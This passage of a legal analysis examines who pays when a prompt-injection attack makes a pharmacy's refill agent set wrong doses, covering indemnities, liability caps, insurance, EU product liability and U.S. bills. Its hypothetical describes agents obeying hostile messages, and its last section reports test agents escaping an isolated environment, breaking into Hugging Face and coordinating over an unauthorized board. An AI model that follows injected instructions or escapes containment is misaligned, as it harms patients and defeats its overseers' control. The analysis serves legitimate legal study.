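The chain's best defense is that it never agreed to pay for the supplier's own negligence, which neither indemnity clause mentions. Texas courts enforce a promise to pay for another party's negligence only if the contract specifically states it. California law, which governs Anthropic's terms for American customers, is more flexible, but courts there also look for clear language before making one company pay for another's active negligence. If the defense succeeded, the $3.75 million loss would stay with the supplier.

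Both agreements also let the company that gives an indemnity control the defense. The chain would therefore choose the lawyers and strategy for a supplier whose interests conflict with its own. Without the indemnity, each company would try to show the jury that the other was more careless, but the chain gains little by proving that the model was poorly secured if it has to pay the supplier's share anyway. So the patients may lose a well-informed witness against the supplier.

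An indemnity is worth only what the company that gave it can pay. Suppose the chain has $5 million in assets and insurance, and the patients can collect the full amount from either company. They take $5 million from the chain and the other $5 million from the supplier, whose claim for reimbursement is then worthless. The clause saves the supplier nothing, and the supplier pays $1.25 million more than its original $3.75 million because the chain couldn't cover even its own share.

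In a state with several liability, the indemnity can reduce what the patients collect. There the chain owes them $2.5 million and the supplier owes $1.5 million. If the chain has $3 million, the patients would normally collect all $4 million. But if the supplier pays its share and then demands the $1.5 million back from the chain under the indemnity, the claims on the chain total $4 million. If a court divided the $3 million in proportion to the claims, the patients would get only $1.875 million from the chain, $625,000 less than it owes them. Bankruptcy law sometimes ranks a co-defendant's claim behind the victim's, but it might not do so when each defendant owed a separate share.

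### What a $500,000 cap does to contribution

Now suppose the indemnity fails, the chain pays the patients $10 million, and it seeks contribution from the supplier for its $3.75 million share. If the cap applies to that claim, the chain recovers $500,000 and bears the remaining $9.5 million.

Whether the cap applies to the chain's contribution claim depends on the contract's wording. Anthropic's clause covers damages "arising out of or related to these Terms" and expressly includes negligence and strict product liability, so it probably covers a claim over a service supplied under those terms. OpenAI's clause limits liability "under the agreement," and the chain could argue that its right to contribution comes from state law rather than the agreement. OpenAI's cap also excludes gross negligence, which the chain might establish if it could prove that the supplier knew the same attack was hitting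 other customers and did nothing.

Each cap protects both companies, so it can also hurt the supplier. If the patients collected the full $10 million from the supplier and the indemnity failed, the supplier could recover only $500,000 from the chain.

| Situation | Chain bears | Supplier bears |
|---|---|---|
| No contract clause applies | $6.25 million | $3.75 million |
| Indemnity applies and the chain can pay | $10 million | none |
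| Indemnity applies but the chain has only $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Indemnity fails, cap applies, chain pays the patients | $9.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Indemnity fails, cap applies, supplier pays the patients | $0.5 million | $9.5 million |

The rows are all based on the assumption that the patients can collect the whole sum from either company. With the cap in force, the final split of the loss depends mostly on which company the patients choose to pursue, so a wealthy supplier has reason to worry.

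Customers with enough bargaining power can get different terms. OpenAI's agreement for federal agencies, which the government approved in April 2026, doesn't require the customer to indemnify the company. It also removes the liability cap for injury or death caused by the company's negligence. The law generally bars federal agencies from promising open-ended reimbursement, and a private pharmacy can't give that reason for refusing. Still, the agreement is evidence that a supplier can do business without these protections, at least with a buyer it wants.

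### Why the clauses don't bind the patients

A contract binds the parties who agreed to it. The patients never accepted the supplier's terms, so the cap and disclaimers in those terms don't limit what the patients can recover from the supplier. But they probably clicked through some terms from the chain before using the refill agent, and those may include a disclaimer too.

Under Section 18 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a seller of a new product cannot use a disclaimer, a limit on remedies or a buyer's waiver to defeat an otherwise valid product liability claim for harm to a person. The drafters doubted that ordinary buyers have the information and bargaining power to give up such rights fairly. They left open whether well-informed consumers with strong representatives could trade some of those rights for other benefits.

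If the court treats the agent as a service, § 18 doesn't apply, but the chain's disclaimer would still be hard to enforce. A pharmacy is in much the same position as the hospital in Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California (1963), which required patients to release it from liability for negligence before admitting them. California's supreme court refused to enforce the release because the hospital provided an essential service to people with little power to refuse.

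A court is more likely to enforce an arbitration clause. The clause would send a patient's claim against the chain to a private arbitrator instead of a jury, but wouldn't necessarily reduce what the chain owes. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms also require arbitration of disputes with their customers. A jury might therefore decide what the patients recover, while an arbitrator decides who reimburses whom.

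Customers in the theft variant have less protection because they lost money and data, while § 18 covers harm to persons. The chain's own losses are even harder to recover from the supplier. If the attack cost the chain $2 million in lost business and customer notices, Anthropic's terms would exclude much of that as consequential loss and cap recovery of the rest at a year's fees.

Courts usually enforce liability limits of this kind between businesses. The Uniform Commercial Code, which most states follow for sales of goods, presumes that excluding consequential damages for personal injury from consumer goods is unconscionable, but makes no such presumption for commercial losses. An integrator challenging such a limit would generally have to show both that it had no real choice and that the term was unreasonably harsh.

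Small businesses occasionally persuade courts not to enforce terms that limit a supplier's liability. In A&M Produce v. FMC (1982), a California appeals court refused to enforce a disclaimer and a damages limit against a farming company that had bought unsuitable equipment for sorting tomatoes. The seller had put the terms in a printed form, and the buyer had no experience with such machines. A two-person startup that accepts a supplier's online terms could make a similar argument, while a national pharmacy chain would find it difficult. California also refuses to enforce clauses that limit damages for willful injury, but the supplier in the pharmacy case was only careless. Some American bills would void certain clauses between AI companies outright.

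### Which insurance policies respond

Companies usually buy several kinds of liability insurance, and an injury that software causes can fall between them. Wordings vary, but the usual pattern is this:

| Policy | Pharmacy case | Theft variant |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Covers accidental bodily injury, unless an exclusion for professional services or AI applies | Covers little, since stolen money and data are not physical damage |
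| Professional liability | Covers errors in dispensing medicine | Covers little |
| Cyber | Pays to investigate the attack, but often excludes bodily injury | Pays for notices and data claims, and sometimes for stolen funds |
| Technology errors and omissions | Often excludes bodily injury | Covers customers' financial losses when a technology product fails |

The chain would claim first on its professional and general liability policies. The supplier probably bought its technology policy to cover claims by business customers, so that policy may not cover an injured patient's claim. The usual exclusion for intended harm wouldn't remove the chain's cover, because the attacker intended the harm and the chain did not.

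A common general liability limit is $1 million per occurrence and $2 million a year, and policyholders can buy more coverage above that. If the court treats the hostile message as one occurrence, the basic policy pays at most $1 million, however many patients took the wrong dose. If the court counts each wrong dose separately, the policy could pay up to $2 million.

General liability insurance may also cover the indemnity. The standard form excludes liability that a company takes on by contract, except when the company has agreed to bear another business's tort liability for bodily injury. The chain's insurer might therefore have to pay the supplier's $3.75 million, up to the policy's limit. Some insurers narrow the exception to injuries that the insured company at least partly caused, which would still include this injury. An insurer that pays the chain's losses can usually take over the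 chain's claim against the supplier, but the supplier's $500,000 cap applies to the insurer too.

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms for much of the industry, wrote three of them:

- One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation.
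- A narrower one removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.
- The last applies to policies that specifically cover products and completed work.

The exclusions are optional, so a company has to check whether its own policy includes them. The first exclusion would probably apply to the pharmacy case, because courts tend to read phrases such as "arising out of" broadly in exclusions as well as in grants of cover. The pharmacy chain could argue that its real mistake was leaving out an ordinary dose check, but that mistake mattered only because a generative model was setting doses. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for professional and management policies, which applies to almost any use of AI.

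An insurance exclusion can move the loss to the supplier. Suppose a startup has $1 million in assets and $4 million of insurance, which together would pay half of the patients' $10 million in damages. If an exclusion removes the insurance, a jointly liable supplier again has to pay $9 million, and the startup's indemnity is nearly worthless. Landlords and general contractors commonly deal with this risk by requiring proof of insurance from the businesses they work with. A model supplier could require the same from customers in medicine.

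Other insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a company that assesses AI systems, launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London that covers losses when a system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, for example, the policy could pay. This suits a product that deteriorates, but is less useful for a refill agent that worked as well as ever until an attacker found a weakness nobody had tested. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company audits agents against its own safety standard and links the insurance to the result.

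A company can lose its cover under any of these policies if it gives a false answer on the application. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy, alleging that the company had overstated its use of multifactor authentication, and the two sides agreed to cancel it. If the chain had falsely told its insurer that a pharmacist approved every change of dose, it too could lose its cover after the attack.

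### The case for leaving it to contract

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, thinks contracts should play a far larger role in deciding who bears the loss. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argues that companies that deal with each other are best placed to divide responsibility for foreseeable harms. Software makers have long avoided most tort liability by selling their products as is. Ball expects courts to stop accepting this for AI, and would rather see a replacement deliberately designed than wait for judges and juries to create one.

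Ball proposes that AI systems negotiate the contract for each commercial use of an agent, setting the terms according to the risks they estimate. A florist might get an indemnity worth millions of dollars, while a hospital might get much less. Legislators could set minimum terms, and suppliers would publish basic information about their models' reliability and security. In return for taking part, AI companies would get a shield against tort claims. Ball does not think the scheme would suit catastrophes such as an accidental pandemic.

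He prefers it mainly because the parties know more about their own risks than a distant regulator or court does, and because a customer would know in advance what it will receive, instead of depending on what he calls the "casino dynamics" of lawsuits. He adds that the contract might pay more where legislators have capped tort damages.

In the pharmacy case, this could work well between the two companies. The supplier might offer the chain a $5 million indemnity only if a pharmacist approves every change of dose. That would give the chain a financial reason to take the precaution it left out. Current terms don't do this for injuries. Ball writes that cloud companies routinely indemnify low-risk uses, but the indemnities in the terms above cover intellectual property claims, and the published terms are the same for a florist as for a pharmacy.

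A commenter on the essay objected that Ball had missed the central question, which is what a careless AI developer owes an injured person who never agreed to a contract with it.

Ball asks who should pay if a prompt injection attack causes a third party financial harm, and suggests that the contracts could include compensation for bystanders. Contract law allows this, since companies can promise money to an outsider, who can enforce the promise if they meant to benefit her. But they can't waive her right to sue by agreeing between themselves. Only the tort shield would take that right away, and it would need a statute.

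Workers' compensation made a similar exchange, taking away most of an injured employee's right to sue the employer and providing benefits without proof of fault, but legislators set those benefits. If the chain and the supplier could set the benefits themselves, they might promise the patients $2 million in total, and the shield would cost the patients $8 million. Ball would let legislators impose minimum terms, but he describes these as protection for users. His proposal would need equally firm minimums for bystanders, close to what they could have won in court.

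Much of his proposal would still be useful without the shield. The patients could sue whichever company was at fault, and the contract would decide only how the companies divided the damages afterward.

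## How European Union law divides the liability

Under European Union law, the pharmacy chain and the model supplier may agree on who finally pays, but no contract can limit what either company owes an injured person under Article 15 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). Contracts would have the same role in Ball's proposal without the tort shield. The directive, usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces one from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were careful. Article 4 lists software as a product, while American courts have not settled whether it is one.

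### Start date and national laws

The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The version published in 2024 had "after 9 December", which would have left a product launched on December 9 under neither the old rules nor the new ones, and a correction in May 2026 fixed this. An agent launched in November 2026 stays under the 1985 directive, unless a later update changes it so much that the law treats it as a new product.

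Member states have until December 9 to transpose the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Germany has since finished. Its parliament passed the new act on October 8, and the official gazette published it on October 27 (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Austria still had only a ministry draft on December 4.

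If a member state misses the deadline for transposing the directive, patients there generally can't enforce it against a private company. Its courts would have to interpret the existing product liability law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. The patients might also have a claim against the state for losses caused by the delay.

### When a hosted service counts as software

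The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, treat software as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or is supplied as a hosted service (Recital 13). But they exclude services as such (Recital 17), so applying the directive requires distinguishing hosted software from a service that a company performs with software.

The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) suggests asking who mainly uses the software. A person who buys a defective car uses a product, while a passenger in a taxi receives a service, even if the car is the same. The institute, a non-profit body that works on European law reform, proposes four questions:

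1. Who decides to use this software and not some other means?
2. Who decides when and how often to run it?
3. Who enters the prompts or other data?
4. Who mainly oversees and checks the output?

A companion chatbot for consumers is clearly a product under this test. The supplier's hosted model should be one too, because the chain chose it, decides when the agent calls it, writes the system prompt, and is the company that should check the results.

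The refill agent is a harder case. Patients decide when to ask for a refill and type the request, but the chain chose the software and connected it to the records, and patients have no real way to check a dose. The institute gives the example of a hospital that uses another company's AI to detect cancer. The AI is a product in a claim against its developer, but interpreting its output is a service in a claim against the hospital. The chain would like to be treated as a service provider, like the hospital.

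Because the chain built the agent itself, it could be liable as the manufacturer even if its patients receive only a service. In Veedfald (2001), a Danish hospital pharmacy had made a defective fluid, and another hospital under the same owner used it to prepare a kidney for transplant. The EU's Court of Justice held that product liability could apply even though the fluid had never been on sale. Article 4(10) of the new directive follows this approach by defining manufacturers to include companies that develop a product for their own use. The institute warns that the Court might not extend Veedfald to software closely interwoven with a service.

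In 2011 the Court decided that a hospital was not liable as a producer for burns from a heated mattress that another company had made. A pharmacy chain that bought a finished refill agent might likewise avoid liability under the directive. It probably could not if it put its own brand on the agent, because Article 4(10) also covers companies that present themselves as the manufacturer. Pharmacies therefore have some reason to buy an agent and leave the vendor's name on it, even though this does not make patients safer.

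The institute also describes a less direct argument, that a service people reach through an app could count as a component of the app if the app can't perform its functions without it. The institute wonders whether this is too far-fetched. The argument is much stronger for a model inside an agent, because the agent does nothing without the model. If the agent is a product, the supplier gains little by calling its model a service.

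Information is not a product under Recital 13. Bertuzzi (2024), in *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, expected AI companies to rely on this, citing a judgment that refused to apply product liability to bad health advice in a newspaper. The institute would limit the exclusion to content that a system merely displays. On that reading, if a user's post about a horseradish poultice has a typo that turns eight minutes into eight hours, a platform that only displays the post would not be liable for the burned skin, but it would be if its AI wrote the faulty recipe. If courts agree, victims in the stranger variant will find it easier to start a claim than in the United States, where judges have been reluctant to treat ideas as products.

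### The harm that patients can claim for

Article 6 covers death and personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm. It also covers the destruction or corruption of data not used professionally, and damage to property other than the defective product itself and property used only for work. Only natural persons can claim, so the chain can't use the directive to recover its own losses from the supplier. Health insurers that have paid a patient's bills may take over that part of the claim.

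The theft variant mostly falls outside these categories, because stolen money is purely economic loss and copying data neither destroys nor corrupts it. Patients whose data was copied would turn to the EU's data protection regulation. It is more generous than American federal law in that fear of misuse can itself be damage for which a person may claim, as the Court of Justice held in 2023 after hackers had broken into a Bulgarian tax agency.

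### What makes a model or an agent defective

A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, its reasonably foreseeable use, the products it will work with, and safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. Recital 32 confirms that a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective.

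The directive's test for a defect resembles the American consumer-expectations test more than the risk-utility test. The European Law Institute reads it as letting a claimant succeed without examining the code or describing a better design. Lawyers dispute whether courts may weigh the costs and benefits of a safer product, and the Court of Justice has not yet decided. A supplier might therefore be unable to defend itself by showing that a filter would have cost more than it saved. The institute adds that software almost always has some errors, so harm alone doesn't prove a defect. The directive sets no numerical standard for how much resistance to attack the public may expect, so judges will have to decide.

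Some details of Article 7 favor the patients. If a manufacturer keeps control of a product after release, the court judges the product's safety as of the moment it leaves that control. A hosted model never leaves its supplier's control, so the supplier can't rely on the standards of launch day. Under Recital 31, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Under Article 7, courts must also consider whether a product whose very purpose is to prevent damage failed to do so. Recital 33 gives the example of a smoke alarm, and a separately sold filter against hostile messages might be another.

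Other details favor the companies. A product is not defective solely because somebody sells a better one, so a competitor's stronger model is evidence of a defect but doesn't prove it. Recital 46 limits foreseeable use to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour." The patients in the pharmacy case used the agent lawfully, regardless of what the outsider did. In the stranger variant, the user himself was breaking the law, and the supplier could argue that the public isn't entitled to expect safety from that kind of use. The victim would answer that Article 7 requires courts to consider every circumstance, and that suppliers train models to refuse criminals because they expect criminals to use them.

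### Access to evidence and presumptions

The patients must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. If they present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, Article 9 requires the court to order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. A company may have to compile new documents from its records, and the court can demand a version that is easy to understand. American plaintiffs have long had wide access to a defendant's files, but many Europeans have not. Reed Smith reports that Belgium's government has acknowledged that the directive goes beyond existing Belgian rules.

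Under Article 10(2), the court presumes a defect if:

- the company fails to disclose evidence it had to disclose;
- the product breaks mandatory safety requirements that are meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

An agent that overrides a dose limit during a routine refill looks like an obvious malfunction. The chain would argue that an attack is not an ordinary circumstance, but the patients need to show only ordinary circumstances or foreseeable use, and their own use was foreseeable. The presumption of defectiveness is harder to apply to the model, because a model is meant to follow instructions.

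Article 10(4) may help more there. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the patients show that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The patients don't have to explain how the AI works. Christiane Wendehorst, a University of Vienna law professor who co-wrote the institute's paper, called the provision a "loose cannon" in an interview with Bertuzzi. She said nobody can predict how national courts will apply it. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may set a lower threshold, which Reed Smith thinks could conflict with the directive's ban on stricter or more lenient national rules. The companies may rebut any of these presumptions.

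The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have given similar help to people suing for fault, by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume a causal link between a company's fault and an AI system's output. Without it, negligence claims over AI depend on each member state's rules.

### How the AI Act bears on defect

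The EU's AI Act contains no general right to damages, but breaching some of its duties could support a presumption that a product is defective. The strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which must keep logs, allow human oversight and resist attempts to manipulate them. The refill agent would probably be high-risk, since software that changes doses is likely to be a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

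Article 25 of the Act determines which companies in the supply chain carry these duties. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on one already on the market, substantially modifies one, or adapts an AI system that was not high-risk to a high-risk purpose. If a pharmacy adapts a general assistant to set doses, the assistant's supplier does not take on the pharmacy's duties. The provider and its component suppliers must also agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The chain is already the provider of its agent, so it would need such an agreement with the supplier.

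These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed parts of the Act (Mittelstand Cafe, *KI-Verordnung*, 2026). The rules for high-risk systems, including Article 25, now start on December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that need a safety assessment under other EU laws, such as medical devices. For an attack in March 2027, the patients would have to rely on the medical device rules, which already require software makers to consider information security.

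The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but providers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models released before August 2, 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026. Providers must tell the companies that build on their models what those models can and can't do. For the most capable models, they must also carry out adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks and protect the models against cyberattacks.

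Bertuzzi suggests that a supplier that conceals a model's limitations could face a presumption of defect. That is possible but uncertain, because the patients would have to persuade a court that the duty to provide documentation is a safety requirement meant to prevent injuries like theirs. The testing duty concerns large-scale risks, and wrong doses at one pharmacy chain may not qualify. Bertuzzi's other prediction, that claimants will find it easier to prove a defect in the application than in the model, is more likely to be right because the Act is much stricter about applications.

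### The supplier's defenses

Under Article 8, the chain is liable for harm from a defective agent, including harm caused by a defective model it built into the agent. The model's supplier is also liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective. If the supplier is outside the EU, the patients can also sue its importer or its authorized representative in the EU. The AI Act requires most foreign suppliers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative, though a court would have to confirm that this appointment is enough to make the representative liable under Article 8.

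Article 11 then lists defenses, which the company must prove. Article 11(1)(f), the closest to § 5 of the American Restatement, protects a component maker if the defect in the finished product is attributable to that product's design or to its manufacturer's instructions. The supplier would point to the missing dose limit. But if the model also lacked a usual defense against hostile messages, the agent's defect has two sources, and the directive leaves open whether "attributable" means wholly or partly. If partly is enough, the maker of a defective component would escape liability whenever the integrator was careless too. That would be hard to reconcile with Recital 53, under which victims should be able to recover from both companies when one uses the other's defective component in its product.

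A company can also escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product's launch. Article 11(2) removes this defense where the manufacturer still controls the cause, whether that is software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification. A supplier controls its product for as long as it can supply updates. It also controls changes that it authorizes, so a supplier that sells fine-tuning for its hosted model would struggle to blame the customer's fine-tuning for a later weakness. The directive does not require updates, but a supplier that leaves a known weakness in place can't argue that the model was safe at launch. A passage from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 31*, also links missing security updates to liability.

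The supplier might instead argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge available anywhere while the supplier had control of the product, not by what its own staff knew. The outcome depends largely on how the court describes the defect. If the defect is the tendency of models to follow hostile messages, it has been publicly known for years. If it is a weakness to one new technique, the defense might succeed, except in states such as Finland that exclude it.

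### Open-source models

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. An integrator that builds such a model into its product is solely liable for the model's defects, because its developers never placed it on the market. Such models are therefore riskier for the integrator, which would have nobody to share the loss with.

Downloadable weights from a large company may not qualify for the open-source exemption. Recital 14 describes licenses that let anyone freely run, change and share the software, but the Llama 4 license binds users to Meta's usage policy. Software also counts as commercial if it is supplied for a price, or for personal data that the company uses for more than security or compatibility. Januschewsky doubts, but is not certain, that a free tool on a company's own website would be exempt. An exemption seems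 even less likely for a model that brings its maker other business.

If the exemption doesn't apply, the supplier of downloadable weights still has better defenses than a host. A company that substantially modifies the model outside the supplier's control and offers it to others becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. That company can escape liability only for harm from a part it did not affect. The patients could argue that the supplier kept control because it can publish a safer version. But under Recital 51, the supplier is not liable for a missing update if installing it was beyond the supplier's control, and the supplier cannot force a pharmacy to replace its copy.

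### The attacker's part and the division between the companies

The directive differs most from American law in Article 13. When a defect and a third party's act together cause damage, the third party's act does not reduce the company's liability to the victim. Recital 55 mentions, as one such third party, an attacker who exploits a product's cybersecurity vulnerability. Only the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom that person is responsible, can reduce the company's liability.

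The patients must still show a defect and a causal link, and national law defines causation. A company could therefore argue that a particular crime was too remote from the defect. The institute notes that national rules must not undermine the directive's effectiveness, and a court that excused companies whenever someone exploited a vulnerability would leave Article 13 with little effect.

If both companies are liable, Article 12 lets the patients collect everything from either of them. Under Article 14, the company that pays can then claim against the other according to national law. In German law, the division has traditionally depended on which company was the main cause of the damage. The directive sets no percentages, so two states could divide the same loss differently even though the patients receive full compensation in both.

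The integrator may agree by contract not to seek reimbursement from the maker of a software component if that company has fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. These figures include partner and linked companies, so a small laboratory that belongs to a large group doesn't qualify. The patients can still sue the small company even if the integrator has agreed not to seek reimbursement.

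Bertuzzi expected large model suppliers to ask their customers for the same waiver that the directive allows small companies. The directive doesn't expressly forbid this, but a customer might argue that allowing the waiver for small companies implies that large ones can't use it. Until a court decides, national contract law will probably govern. Meanwhile, a small integrator gets no protection from a large supplier and may have to pay in full for a defect in a model it could not inspect.

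### The pharmacy case with €10 million in damages

Suppose the attack happens in Germany in March 2027, on an agent that the chain launched in January. If the court finds both the agent and the model defective, the patients can recover up to the full €10 million from either company, and the attacker's 60% share of the blame does not reduce that amount. If the court then divides the loss between the companies in the earlier ratio of 25 to 15, the chain pays €6.25 million and the supplier €3.75 million. American reallocation produces the same split, but only some states use it.

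If the model was sound, or the supplier proves that the agent's design was to blame, the chain bears the whole €10 million.

The third possibility is that the chain persuades the court that it provided only a service, and the court refuses to follow Veedfald. The patients could then sue the chain only under other national law, such as for negligence. The supplier's model would be the product itself rather than a component of someone else's product, so the defense in Article 11(1)(f) would apparently be unavailable. If the model was defective, the supplier could therefore owe €10 million under the directive.

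| Point | Under the directive | Under American law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | The patients need not prove one | A judge may find that the supplier owed none |
| Dangerous design of the agent | The supplier must prove that this caused the agent's defect | The patients must prove that the model was defective or that the supplier took part in the integration |
| Attacker's €6 million share | The patients can collect it from either liable company | The patients lose it in many states with several liability |
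| Sound model, but the supplier's engineers helped design the agent | Liable only if the court treats the supplier as a maker of the agent | Liable under § 5(b) if the integration caused the defect |
| Pain and suffering | National law decides, and awards are often modest | A jury usually decides |

The last two rows can favor American patients. The same injuries might also produce a much smaller total in Europe, where public health systems pay many of the medical bills. Those systems may then seek reimbursement from the companies, however.

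In the stranger variant the supplier again has no component defense. The victim doesn't have to be a customer, because the directive protects any natural person injured by a defective product. She still has to show that the public is entitled to expect the assistant to resist this kind of criminal, and that its answer caused her injury. The institute points out that when software only prompts a person to act, national law decides whether the software caused the harm. Article 13 helps her only after she has proved both points.

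## What bills in the United States would change

The European directive settles whether software is a product and whether an attacker's crime reduces what a company owes. American courts still argue over both questions. Several U.S. bills would settle them too, though not always in the patients' favor.

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is to make the creators of AI liable for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). That approach depends on law that is still uncertain. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it remains unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Congress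 could settle this but has passed very little on AI. The only enacted statute in the law firm Steptoe's selective August list, *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), concerns sexual images published without consent.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. In his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car, where parents can sue the maker if the car injures their child.

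The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would treat every AI system as a product and let injured people sue in federal court. Its definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury, so a customer in the theft variant could claim for stolen money, which negligence law often doesn't allow. Businesses may have less protection than the bill's headings suggest, because the headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer," but § 301 gives the right to sue only to individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general.

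Under § 101, a developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system. A developer is liable if one of these caused the harm:

1. careless design
2. careless instructions or warnings
3. a broken express warranty, meaning a specific promise about the product
4. a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous when somebody used or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way

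The fourth ground is strict liability, which covers foreseeable misuse, so a supplier could not avoid liability merely by showing that someone jailbroke its model. The victim would still have to prove that the defect was a proximate cause of the injury, and the supplier could still argue that the attacker's crime was a superseding cause.

To win a claim for careless design, the victim must normally prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, much as under the Restatement, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable." The bill doesn't clearly apply the same requirement to the strict liability claim. The patients' lawyer would surely plead strict liability and offer no alternative design, and the supplier would reply that a court can't call a model defective without comparing it to an alternative.

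Section 102 would make a deployer, meaning anyone who uses or operates an AI system, liable as if it were the developer in two situations. The first is when the deployer intentionally misused the product, contrary to its intended use, and the misuse caused the harm. The second is when the deployer substantially modified the product, meaning it deliberately made a change that altered the product's purpose, function or design and that the developer neither authorized nor could reasonably anticipate. Ordinary fine-tuning that a supplier sells as a service would probably not count as a substantial modification.

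A court would infer the intended use from the product's market only if the developer had not specified one, so developers would have a reason to write narrow uses into their terms. If the terms excluded medical treatment, a pharmacy chain that let the model change doses might be liable as a developer for that alone.

Neither situation covers a company that uses a model as intended but carelessly. That looks like a serious gap, since the chain's main mistake was to leave out a dose limit. In the pharmacy case, the patients can still bring the federal claim because the chain designed the refill agent, which is itself an AI system. That makes the chain the agent's developer under § 101, whatever it did to the model. A chain that bought a finished agent and set it up badly might escape the federal claim, though the patients could sue it for negligence under state law.

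The definition of a deployer is broad enough to include the attacker in the stranger variant. He uses the assistant for his own purposes and deliberately misuses it, so he is liable as though he had built it. The drafters may not have intended this. Holding him liable wouldn't get the victim any money, but it could affect how much the supplier owes under § 302.

### Dismissal, stand-in liability and void contract terms

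Section 302 of the AI LEAD Act mostly protects deployers. If the developer is before the court and can pay, the judge must dismiss the deployer from the case on request, unless the deployer is liable under § 102. If the developer is insolvent or out of the court's reach, the deployer may have to pay whatever the developer would have owed, and can then seek reimbursement. If the chain had built its AI agent on weights from a foreign laboratory that ignored the lawsuit, the chain could owe the laboratory's share as well as its own. To make this less common, the bill requires foreign developers to name an agent in the United States who can receive lawsuits.

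When both companies contributed to the harm, § 302(c) makes each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct." The wording is confusing because liability for a portion sounds like several liability. The patients would argue that each company's mistake caused all of the harm from every overdose, so each company's "portion" is 100%. The companies would argue that each owes only a percentage of the damages. The section doesn't mention an attacker who is neither developer nor deployer.

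In the stranger variant, where the attacker is a deployer, the supplier could argue that § 302(c) leaves the attacker's share of liability with the attacker. If that argument succeeded, the victim would recover only the supplier's share.

Section 201 would make some contract terms unenforceable. A developer's contract with a deployer could not waive any right, rule out a forum or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability for harm under § 101. A court could therefore refuse to enforce the $500,000 cap on the chain's claim against the supplier, or an arbitration clause. It is less clear whether § 201 would bar the chain's promise to indemnify the supplier, because that promise shifts the supplier's liability without limiting what the patients can collect. The chain could argue that § 302(d) gives a deployer that stands in for the developer a right to reimbursement from the developer, and that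 a promise to indemnify the developer waives that right.

Section 304 would let states keep or adopt stronger protections. The bill would also cover injuries that happened before it became law, as long as the victim sued afterward and within the time limit, normally four years from discovering the harm and its cause. The bill, introduced as the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), went to the Judiciary Committee and has not become law. PolicyRisk, a website that tracks bills, lists Hawley (a Republican), Peter Welch (a Democrat) and Angus King (an independent) as cosponsors.

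### The July 2026 incident and the bills on AI agents

Later bills responded to an event with no human attacker. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that about 700 agents carried out the attack and that more than 1,200 used an unauthorized message board to coordinate it. Members of Congress soon proposed mandatory shutdown controls (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) and federal standards for securing agents (Axios, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Neither measure would decide who pays an injured person.

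The incident exposed a gap in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors must show that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. No one at OpenAI had told the agents to break in. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the incident would read like an indictment with a confession if they had described employees instead of agents.

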